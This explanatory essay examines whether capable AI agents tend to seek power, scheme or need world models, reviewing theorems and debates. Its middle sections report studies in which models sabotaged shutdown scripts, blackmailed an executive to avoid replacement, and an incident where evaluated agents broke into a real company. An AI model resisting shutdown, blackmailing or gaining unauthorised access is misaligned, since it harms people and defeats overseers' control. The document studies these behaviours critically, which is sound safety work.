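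Tarsney gets further by assuming that an agent cares only about final outcomes, of which there are at least three. He also assumes that it maximises expected utility, although he is sceptical of the argument that every well-optimised agent must. He represents our ignorance of its goals with a probability distribution over utility functions that meets three conditions. It is symmetric, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes a utility function more or less probable. It doesn't rule out any range of utility functions in advance. And it assigns zero probability to agents that value every outcome equally, since they have no goals to pursue.

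An agent's power in a given position depends on which probability distributions over outcomes it could produce from there. If one position allows everything that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose the first, because doing so can't leave it worse off and for some goals leaves it better off.

The prediction becomes practically certain if a position gives the agent more control over every outcome. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can give any outcome it chooses a 50 per cent chance, with the other two equally likely. In a second position, it can raise that chance to 60 per cent. Whatever the agent wants, it will choose the second position.

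Gallow warns that results like this can be true but uninteresting. Having power can't hurt an agent if getting it requires no sacrifice, but the same is true of birthday candles. Tarsney admits that his first proofs are elementary, but he replies that they show agents will make sacrifices for control, because any agent that stands to gain control in every direction will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

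The larger difficulty is that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so one option rarely includes everything another offers. Tarsney makes some progress by ignoring which particular outcomes an agent controls and comparing only how much control it has. But he also proves that no ranking of all positions, by power or anything else, can correctly predict for every pair which position an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

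His proof uses two positions that appeal to different kinds of agent. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. With a veto, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. With a boost, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent gives a utility of 0 to one outcome and 1 to the other three. A demanding agent gives 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest. The table shows the highest expected utility each agent can get.

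| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 5/6 |
| Demanding | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent chooses the veto and the demanding agent chooses the boost. Even if we know nothing about which outcomes an agent likes, we can think that most agents are easily pleased or that most are demanding. These views lead to opposite predictions, so no ranking can be right under both.

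An agent's choice is easier to predict when it could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Absolute power includes everything the agent could do from any other position, so no agent of the kind Tarsney describes would prefer a different one. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. But how much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on what it already has. Suppose a failed attempt leads to an outcome with a utility of 0. The demanding agent can expect a utility of 1/2 from the boost, so it would gamble on absolute power if its chance of success were better than 1/2. The easily pleased agent gets a utility of 1 from the veto, so it has no reason to gamble.

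Tarsney expects weaker predictions in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power and pursuing power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life. But he writes that even a 50–50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power "would be more than enough to worry about".

An agent might also intrinsically dislike seizing power. If so, we couldn't be certain in any situation that it would pursue power. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it just as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. The usefulness of power would then still make the agent more likely to pursue it than avoid it. But this argument applies only if we know nothing about the agent, and developers usually know something about what they have trained an agent to do.

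Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from others, either. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested something else, the rest would agree. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza, but not at the others' expense. Agents have reason to compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open when an agent with unknown goals would have reason to disempower others, and the claim about catastrophic pursuit depends on the answer.

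## Does training produce the power-seeking that the theorems describe?

The power-seeking theorems concern the share of possible goals under which an optimal agent would seek power, but a training run produces only one agent. If an optimal agent would avoid shutdown under 90 of every 100 possible goals, we still can't infer that a trained agent probably will too, unless training produces the two kinds of goals in roughly that proportion. Developers choose what to reward, and training itself favors some goals over others, so anyone who uses the theorems to forecast has to explain why the share of possible goals is a guide to what training produces.

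### Treating possibilities as equally likely

The usual justification is the principle of indifference, under which we give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities then depend on how we divide the possibilities. Suppose a friend has hidden a key in a drawer in either the kitchen, which has nine drawers, or the bedroom, which has one. The chance that the key is in the kitchen is 1/2 if we treat the rooms as equally likely, but 9/10 if we treat the drawers as equally likely. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in their 2024 essay for AI Optimists, point out that we could give any event a 50 per cent chance by dividing the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't". They add that the principle works for dice only because people make them that way. If a die were equally likely to come to rest at any angle, it would often balance on a corner.

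Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, concedes that the principle "has fallen from grace" among philosophers but defends a version of it. He appeals to a thought experiment in which our confidence in any one outcome should fall as we add possible outcomes. That seems right for the key, since we should be less sure it is in the kitchen if the house turns out to have ten more rooms. So the number of possibilities can matter, but the thought experiment doesn't tell us whether to count rooms or drawers. The power-seeking count has the same problem, as Dreamland showed. It would help more to know how training selects goals, just as it would help more to know how our friend chooses hiding places.

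### Agents that are easy to redirect

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli try to close the gap by dropping the assumption that agents are optimal. They consider any procedure whose decisions depend on an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. They call it retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if the same rearrangement of the setting always switches its choice from the first set to the second. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

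Suppose Pac-Man's game can end with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, and a program reads a number from one to six. It sends Pac-Man to the ghost if the number is one, and to a fruit otherwise. Changing the number from one to any other saves him, so he survives under five of the six settings, even though the program doesn't maximise anything. By contrast, a program that always sends Pac-Man to the ghost isn't retargetable, because changing the number doesn't change where he goes.

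Turner and Tadepalli argue that better learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable, meaning that changing the rewards can more easily change what the trained agent does. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player explores rooms and collects items. An early algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could send it elsewhere. A better explorer could find the sword in a later room. If it stayed in the first room for a key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword would make it leave to get the sword. In 2022, they speculated that real-world agents would similarly become easier to redirect towards outcomes that require power, and that the agents of the time seemed safe partly because they couldn't yet carry out such plans. Agents have become far more capable since then.

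This result covers many more procedures than the theorem about optimal agents, but it still counts settings without showing which ones developers will use. A taxi driver may be willing to go to any address in the country, and most of those addresses are far away, but most of her journeys are short because passengers don't choose addresses at random. Similarly, developers want agents they can direct to many tasks, but they could direct them to tasks that need little power.

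The result also depends on whether the setting assigns rewards to immediate moves or to final outcomes. Suppose the player will die unless he climbs down a ladder, and he has four other possible moves. If each immediate move has a reward, most rearrangements of those rewards make some other move best, and he dies. If the rewards are for final outcomes, most rearrangements make it best to climb down, because he can reach many more outcomes by staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider the second case more worrying and more useful in practice. They are probably right, since people usually want an agent to achieve results, but this is a claim about how people will build agents and doesn't follow from the theorem.

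### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only goals that fit what the agent did in training, meaning reward functions under which its behaviour there was optimal. In the game where the coin was always at the end of the level, both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit. They then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on.

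The proof relies on the fact that training doesn't settle the rewards of states the agent has never visited, so we can swap those rewards and still have a goal that fits the training. Suppose shutdown gives a one-time reward of 10, while a library gives 3 per visit and the agent can expect the equivalent of two visits after discounting. The library earns 6 in total, so an optimal agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down earns 3 and the library earns 20, so an optimal agent keeps running.

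The same swap works for every state that the agent can revisit often enough. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to n different goals that favour carrying on, so the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals. With nine states, this minimum is 90 per cent. It rises as the agent gives more weight to the future, because more states then qualify.

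To turn this share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits. They list both as simplifying assumptions that need further study. The second applies the principle of indifference again, this time to a smaller set of goals.

The coin game gives a reason to doubt that training produces the power-seeking the theorems describe. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay recalls that when the researchers moved the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin. Countless strange goals also fitted those levels, and a random draw would almost certainly have picked one of them. Training evidently favoured the simpler goal that the researchers had in mind. But this is one small game, and in other cases the simplest goal that fits might be a bad one.

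The proof also assumes that the agent never experienced shutdown in training and can't return from the new situation to any state it encountered in training. If developers had rewarded the agent for shutting down on request, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state would produce a goal that no longer fits the training. Developers can therefore weaken the argument by including shutdown in training, although an agent might still treat an unfamiliar kind of shutdown differently.

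### Could the agent easily have had other goals?

Thorstad objects that facts about how an agent would act if its goals were rearranged don't tell us what it will do, because it acts on the goals it has. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four acts, and in 18 of them a crime gets the highest value. But this doesn't make him likely to commit a crime, and neither would adding more crimes to the list.

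Thorstad thinks the rearrangements are most naturally read as agents we might have trained by accident, but that a defender of this reading must explain how training could easily have produced them. He says his own upbringing made it very unlikely that he would value robbery above kindness, so his actual values were not a matter of luck. He expects the same to be true of an AI that can learn about morality and has been trained reasonably well.

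The comparison with people is open to question, since evolution and upbringing shaped Thorstad in ways that training may not reproduce. He supports it by pointing to language models' grasp of human values. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a model needn't take a badly worded goal literally. But it only shows how a model answers a question, and models may act differently when given a task and the tools to do it.

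Turner has since criticized his earlier approach. By 2022 he was arguing that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce agents that pursue reward. In 2024 he wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into power-seeking theorems because he had once assumed that it does, and he described his two papers on the subject as irrelevant counting arguments. He is less critical of the paper on retargetability, which he thinks could apply to realistic agents. He also doesn't claim that advanced AI will be safe. He worries about people deliberately turning models into agents and giving them large projects, a danger that doesn't depend on counting goals.

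### Counting schemers

A similar dispute concerns Carlsmith's counting argument for expecting schemers, which are AIs that behave well in training to serve hidden goals. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he says a schemer must understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the current episode, and expect that earning reward now will help it, or other AIs, gain power. An episode is roughly the period over which training rewards the AI for results.

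The argument starts from the wide range of goals a schemer could have. If developers reward an agent for collecting gold coins, an honest agent has to want gold coins or something very close to them. A schemer could want to maximize paperclips, staples, or happiness over all time, and in each case would collect the coins to avoid detection.

In the strict form of the argument, it follows from this that training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith doesn't rely on that form, because training might favour honest models as a class. Similarly, someone who prefers Mexican food may still choose a Mexican restaurant in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, on which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we learn why training would avoid it. He put the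 chance of scheming at roughly 25 per cent for goal-directed AIs that are trained by standard methods and sophisticated enough to scheme, though he described such numbers as coming from his gut.

Both versions assume that scheming would serve the hidden goal, which Carlsmith doubts in some cases. He imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine continually adjusts his brain to make him better at stacking. He might end up caring about bricks instead of the charity. Training could change a schemer's goal in the same way, and the schemer would then have gained nothing by playing along.

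Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalize. They describe a network that researchers trained on 992 of the 100,000,000 possible addition problems with two four-digit numbers. A function that fits those 992 examples could give any of 19,999 possible sums for each remaining problem, so nearly all the functions that fit get almost every other problem wrong. Yet networks trained this way do learn to solve addition problems they haven't seen.

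Some networks do well on the training examples and badly on everything else, but ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which researchers deliberately trained such networks, whose weights were often close to those of good ones. They conclude that counting arguments give us no reason to expect schemers, and they put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

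Several people answered that the addition example should count settings of the weights instead of functions, because training adjusts weights and many settings can produce the same function. Suppose a network's weights are a file of 20 bits. If a general rule for addition takes up 8 bits, the other 12 can be anything, so 4,096 files contain the rule. If a table of memorised answers takes up 15 bits, only 32 files contain it, and even a hundred such tables would account for only 3,200 files. On this count, we should expect networks to learn the rule.

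This is a good defence of counting in general, but it makes the case for schemers harder to make. Anyone arguing for schemers has to compare how many settings of the weights produce them with how many produce honest models. Evan Hubinger, who has long argued that scheming is a serious risk, agreed that researchers don't understand these settings well enough to make the comparison effectively.

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay made a different reply that is harder to answer. A network that has only memorised its training examples fails on new ones, but a competent schemer would pass new tests because passing them is part of its plan. The success of neural networks on new problems is therefore strong evidence against memorisation but much weaker evidence against scheming.

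Some researchers instead argue that simplicity favours scheming. Training seems to favour simple solutions, and since a schemer can have almost any goal, it can have a very simple one. Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal would save little capacity. If a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1 per cent of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up at most a millionth of the model. The model needs to understand what its developers want anyway, so having that as its goal may require hardly any extra capacity. Scheming also requires extra reasoning, which could easily outweigh the saving from a simpler goal.

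The gap between 25 per cent and 0.1 per cent mostly reflects different views about how training works, and neither figure comes from a calculation. Studying how trained models behave is a more promising way to narrow the gap.

### What models do when they face shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research tested whether language models would let someone switch them off in the middle of a task. A model worked through simple maths problems. After the third, it received a notice that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script, which it could edit or disable. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. With an instruction to allow itself to be shut down, it sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

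Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out during the test to find out why it resisted shutdown. They found that it was trying to finish the maths problems, which it treated as its main task. When they changed the instructions to say that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting.

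This counts against the idea that the models valued survival for its own sake. It fits instrumental convergence quite well, since a model that stays on in order to finish its maths is treating survival as a means to an end. But a clear instruction about which aim came first was enough to make the models allow the shutdown, and they were no less capable afterwards. A claim that every model this capable must resist shutdown would therefore be false.

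In a later paper, Palisade reported that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when told explicitly not to, and that the rate reached 97 per cent in some conditions. The models' behaviour varied with the wording and position of the instruction, and they were more likely to resist when the prompt suggested that their own survival was at stake. Counting possible goals would not have predicted most of these differences.

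Anthropic's 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment" tested more harmful behaviour. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Some other models blackmailed him much less often. Several models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway, so the moral understanding that Thorstad found in GPT-4o's answer doesn't guarantee good conduct.

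The researchers had built the scenario so that blackmail was one of very few ways for the model to avoid replacement. We therefore can't use the rates to estimate how often models would choose blackmail in an ordinary office. The models may also have suspected a test. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55.1 per cent of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was real, and 6.5 per cent of the time when it stated that it was being tested. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use.

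In their 2025 paper "Lessons from a Chimp", researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this kind of work and compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Some of the scientists in those projects relied on striking anecdotes and saw human-like language in behaviour that had simpler explanations, such as copying a trainer. The paper finds similar faults in research on AI scheming, including a lack of control conditions and a habit of describing models as if they had human motives. It recommends that researchers define scheming and state which results would be evidence against it.

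The critique applies best to single transcripts in which a model appears to plot. Lynch and colleagues did run controls, and found that blackmail almost vanished when the model faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between its goal and the company's. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran the kind of experiment the critique recommends, comparing two explanations that predicted different results. A harmful act can also matter whatever the explanation for it, since blackmail by an email assistant can harm an executive even if the model was only continuing a familiar kind of story.

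These tests took place in artificial settings and used models from 2025, which today's agents far surpass. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also taking part in an evaluation, but they attacked a real company. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the evaluation was scored. Unauthorised access was useful for that, and the agents pursued it. This is a real case of the step that Thorstad and Gallow question, from something being useful to an agent pursuing it. But one incident can't show how common such behaviour is among capable agents, and it doesn't support the assumption that training produces goals at random.

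## Must every capable agent contain a model of its world?

Besides the arguments about what a capable agent wants, which cover consistency, goals and power, there is a family of arguments about what it must know. They began in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and their conclusion is that anything that controls a system well, or achieves many goals in it, must have a model of that system.

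Richens and colleagues trace the view that capable agents don't need a model of the world to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently just by sensing and reacting. For example, a fielder can reach a high ball by running so that it stays at a constant angle in her view, without working out where it will land.

### The good regulator theorem

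In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that good regulation requires a model of the system being regulated. A regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep the results under control, such as a thermostat or an airport control tower. According to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024), the 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations, though readers still dispute whether it proves the claim in its title.

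In the proof, each state of the system has a fixed probability. The regulator responds to the state with an action, and the state and action together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes the outcome's entropy. Entropy is lower when a few outcomes have most of the probability.

Suppose a greenhouse controller in cold weather sometimes sets the heater to low, which gives 15 degrees, and sometimes to high, which gives 20. If 20 degrees is the more common temperature overall, the controller could make the temperature more predictable by always choosing high. So in any given weather, an optimal controller never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes. It might still alternate between two identical heaters, but Conant and Ashby regard that as unnecessary complexity. The simplest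 optimal controller always does the same thing in the same weather.

In the theorem, a regulator is a "model" of the system as long as it has a rule that assigns one action to each state. The rule can assign the same action to every state, so a controller that keeps the windows shut whatever the weather counts as a model of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that one could assert almost anything, including their own title, and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions", but they believed their definition covered a case worth stating.

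*Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) calls Conant and Ashby's main theorem "correct but trivial and not very interesting". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. One premise is that the regulator sees the system's state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. The theorem follows from its premises, but it can't support Conant and Ashby's further conclusion that a successful brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

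### Two ways to repair it

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives the regulator a reason to store information. The regulator receives some data and stores a summary of it before learning which decision it faces.

Suppose a program studies the morning's weather readings and then has to delete them, keeping as short a note as possible. In the afternoon, someone offers it a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. If the price is always 50p, the program only needs to note whether rain is more likely than not, but if the price could be anything, it has to note the probability itself. At 35p, for example, it should buy the ticket if the chance of rain is 40 per cent but not if it is 30 per cent.

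Wentworth proves a general version of this, in which the note must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities that the agent should assign to the system's possible states, given the data. This is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model. The result requires that the agent decides optimally, that information arrives in more than one stage, that the agent stores as little as it can, and that the later decisions vary enough for any difference in the probabilities to matter to at least one of them. If the agent didn't have to limit its storage, it could keep the raw readings instead, which would still be enough to work out the probabilities. If the decisions hardly varied, the note might only need to record a single yes or no.

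*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the claim about every good regulator but changes the meaning of "model". Its theorem covers agents that see only part of their environment, including organisms that regulate their own bodies. An agent is a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable combined states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then treat the agent's state as a belief about the environment. If a heater keeps a room between 18 and 22 degrees, and is on only when the room is below 20, the observer can read "on" as the belief that the room is between 18 and 20. These beliefs remain true as the heater and the room change.

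Attributing these beliefs to the regulator is another way of saying that it works, and Virgo and colleagues accept that the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can attribute only one, unchanging belief to it, while a detective's beliefs narrow as she finds clues. The theorem applies to both, so it doesn't help us predict whether a capable AI would be more like the detective or the doorstop.

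### Coping with a changed environment

Later researchers reached stronger conclusions by requiring more of the agent. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider agents that still perform well after changes to how their environment works.

A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, so an agent that takes an umbrella whenever the needle drops will usually stay dry. But if somebody pushes the needle down, the agent will carry the umbrella needlessly. An agent that chooses well after any such interference has to treat the weather as the cause of the reading, not the reverse. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that satisfies a regret bound across a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, which is exact if the agent is optimal. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* gives the intuition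 that, to control a result despite disturbances, an agent must take account of whatever influences the result, whatever influences those things, and so on.

### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

In their 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment is a Markov process like the one in the power-seeking theorems, but without rewards. A world model here is an estimate, with bounded error, of the probability of each result of each action in each state.

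The simplest goals are to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. A larger goal is a sequence of simple ones, and its depth is the number of simple goals in the sequence. A goal can also allow alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The regret bound requires that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible rate by at most a fraction δ of that rate.

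To see how an agent's choices reveal a probability, suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. Someone gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- Raise the left arm, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times.
- Raise the right arm, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so its best strategy is to raise the arm that goes with the more likely result. When k is 0, it should raise the right arm, because the door will almost certainly open at least once. When k is 6, the door has a 65 per cent chance of opening more than six times, so the right arm is still better. When k is 7, the door has a 62 per cent chance of opening at most seven times, so the robot should switch to the left. An observer who sees the robot switch at seven out of ten can estimate that the door opens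 on 70 per cent of pushes, without watching the pushes or looking inside the robot.

A less competent robot gives a blurrier answer. If its permitted shortfall is a half, it may switch at six, seven or eight, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible result, the observer can fill in the whole model. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimate is at most

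√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. Each attempt takes two steps and the choice of arm takes one, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21.

For an event with a 50% chance and an agent with a permitted shortfall of 10%, the error could be as large as 0.24 at depth 11, which allows five attempts, so the estimate could be anything from 0.26 to 0.74. At depth 1,001, the error could be at most 0.024, or 0.07 if the permitted shortfall were 90%. An agent can therefore be bad at very long goals and still reveal a good deal about its environment.

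For rare events, however, the limit on the error can be larger than the probability itself. If an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the limit at depth 1,001 with a shortfall of a tenth is about 0.0015, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. An agent could therefore meet this standard and still be ignorant of the kind of rare accident that matters for safety.

A world model becomes necessary only when an agent can achieve goals that take several steps. An agent that pursues only immediate goals can be optimal without one. Suppose a room has two levers, either of which might open a door. An agent that wants the door open at the next step only has to know which lever works more often. It would make the same choice whether the levers worked 90 and 80 per cent of the time or 9 and 8 per cent.

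### Does "contains" mean more than "reveals"?

The theorem shows that someone could work out a world model by questioning the agent. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't show whether or how the agent uses the model, and that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

A device could simply look up the right first action for each goal in an enormous table that someone else worked out. An observer could extract the door's probability from this device just as well as from the robot. The information is in the table, and whoever made the table had to get it from somewhere. But the device can't use it to answer a question that isn't in the table, such as how often the door opens.

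Containing a model in this sense requires more than having the beliefs that Virgo and colleagues let an observer attribute to a doorstop, because the extracted probabilities have to match the real environment. Many people would expect the word to mean more than this, perhaps that some part of the agent keeps track of the world and guides its choices. Richens and colleagues point out that a network's internal activity produces its policy, so the model must be encoded in that activity too, though possibly in a form that nobody can read. The observer also chooses the states used to describe the goals, so the theorem doesn't show whether two agents' own models use the same concepts.

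The published conference version is titled *General agents need world models*. "Need" is right if it means that the agent can't do without the information, but the theorem doesn't show that the agent has to consult a model before it acts.

The experiments don't settle this either. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, then extracted models of the environment from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals. But the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiments therefore show that an observer can recover a model from an imperfect agent that has one, but they don't test whether agents built without a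 model develop one.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents", and that this removes a key motivation for training agents without explicit models. The second conclusion doesn't follow so easily, because developers might still find that training on many tasks is the most efficient way to get the necessary information into an agent, even if nobody designs a component to hold it.

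### How much competence does the theorem assume?

Much of the conclusion comes from the choice of goals. Asking the robot to choose between "at most seven" and "more than seven" is very close to asking it how often the door opens. If it has to choose well for every value of k, it's not surprising that its choices reveal the answer. Someone can work out a secret number the same way, by asking whether it's above five, above six and so on.

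The argument isn't circular, because its premise is only about success, and the proof has to show that even mediocre success requires a world model. But the proof covers only a special sense of "capable", which includes handling requests such as having a door open at most seven times in ten. Customers don't ask robots for this, and an agent could be very useful without doing it well.

Defenders can reply that other goals would probably work too. The proof uses only a small set of goals for each probability, and Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would be enough. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives this reply some support. The robot's choice about ten pushes, written out in full, covers 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes proves a version in which each goal offers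 only two alternatives. The agent then has to master far fewer goals, and the error shrinks faster as the goals get deeper.

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to environments that the agent sees only partly and to agents that choose at random. For random agents, the permitted shortfall must be less than a half. A limit of this kind is needed because a robot could toss a coin to decide which arm to raise, then do its best with the pushes. It would succeed at least half as often as the best possible robot, but we could learn nothing about the door from its choice of arm.

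A harder objection is that the theorem gives the agent no chance to practise. The robot has to raise an arm before it touches the door. If it could try the door a hundred times first, it could start out knowing nothing about the door and still choose well. A traveller in a strange city can get to any address by reading signs and asking for directions, even if she arrives with no map of the city in her head. She is a capable agent in the ordinary sense, and she relies on the world in roughly the way Brooks described. She needs to know a lot about how signs and cities work in general, but that isn't the model of her surroundings that the theorem is about.

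Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents will have to learn as they go in settings where learning an accurate model in advance isn't feasible. Those settings probably include most of the ones where people want to use advanced AI. The theorem fits best where mistakes are too damaging to learn from, because an agent that gets only one attempt must already have the knowledge it needs.

### Models of parts of the world

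Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent could satisfy the regret bound over all goals. They prove that for any limit short of total failure, there is some goal on which an imperfect agent's shortfall exceeds that limit. The proof uses goals that require repeated success. If an agent succeeds at a goal 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent, it will manage ten repetitions in a row only about 35 per cent as often, and fifty about half a per cent as often.

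The proof covers agents whose next action depends only on the goal and the current state, and it lets the goals grow without limit. It therefore doesn't rule out a good regret bound at a fixed depth, which is all that Richens and colleagues assume. But it weakens the idea that longer goals can make the extracted model as accurate as we like.

Suppose an agent's success rate, compared with the best possible, falls by 1 per cent with every step added to the goal. For an event with a 50 per cent chance, the error limit is lowest at a depth of about 100, where it is 0.12. By depth 500 it rises to 0.39, because the agent's growing shortfall outweighs the benefit of the extra attempts, so an observer would learn less about this agent from goals that long.

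Lu and colleagues therefore give guarantees for one transition at a time, where a transition is a particular result of a particular action in a particular state. They ask the agent to choose between having the transition happen exactly r times and exactly r + 1 times in n attempts. If the agent chooses well for every r, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With an even chance, 100 attempts and a permitted shortfall of 1 per cent, this limit is about 0.008, compared with 0.05 under the earlier formula. The improvement depends on the agent being very good at these goals. If the permitted shortfall is 20 per cent, the new limit is 0.09, which is worse than the earlier 0.06.

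Lu and colleagues use an algorithm to decide which transitions qualify. It works out the range of probabilities that would make the agent's choices good enough, then checks whether the true probability lies in that range. If it does, the algorithm guarantees that the agent's implied estimate is close to the true probability. This would be a nearly circular argument that competence requires a model, because the check already compares the agent's choices with the truth. It makes more sense as a way to audit an agent, since a developer may know the probabilities from a simulator or records and want to find out where the agent has them right.

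In one test, Lu and colleagues put an agent in a maze with 625 cells. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, the agent usually fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. It wandered and often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check. These agents planned with explicit models, so the test supports the auditing method more than the claim that such models are necessary.

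The agent could be competent with the key and still have a badly wrong model of the cells around the pen. So even when success requires knowledge, the agent may need to know only about the parts of the world that its tasks depend on. And when the agent fails with the pen, an observer can't tell from its behaviour alone whether its model of those cells is wrong or it plans badly with a good model.

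## Is there a proof that different minds will form the same concepts?

Two agents could have accurate models of the same world and still divide it into different concepts. One might predict the weather from fronts and pressure systems, and the other from an enormous table of readings from individual weather stations. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous the problem that theories can make all the same predictions and still describe the world differently. So even a proof that a capable agent contains a world model wouldn't show that people would recognise the concepts in it.

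John Wentworth thinks that in practice they mostly would. His natural abstraction hypothesis, which he set out in 2021, has three parts:

- For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it.
- Many different kinds of mind learn and use roughly these summaries.
- The summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought.

A spinning gear contains a huge number of jiggling atoms, but noise soon swamps the effects of any one of them. Someone across the room will notice only a few facts about the gear, such as how fast it is turning and perhaps how hot it is. A mind with limited memory therefore has a reason to track the gear's speed and ignore the individual atoms, and people already have a concept of speed.

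Each part of the hypothesis needs its own evidence. The first part is about physics, and it could be true even if different minds chose different summaries. The second could be true even if machines shared many concepts that people lack.

### Two conditions that guarantee translation

Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee of translation in *Natural Latents* concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two things. Suppose these are the left and right halves of a sealed container of gas that has settled to a steady temperature. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two halves but may use different latent variables to explain them.

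Each agent's latent has to satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that once we know the latent, we learn nothing more about the right half by examining the left. Temperature meets this condition almost perfectly. A hot left half suggests a hot right half, but if we already know the temperature, we learn practically nothing about the molecules on the right from the exact movements of those on the left.

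Alice's latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning we can work it out from either half alone. Temperature passes this test too, since a thermometer gives the same reading in either half.

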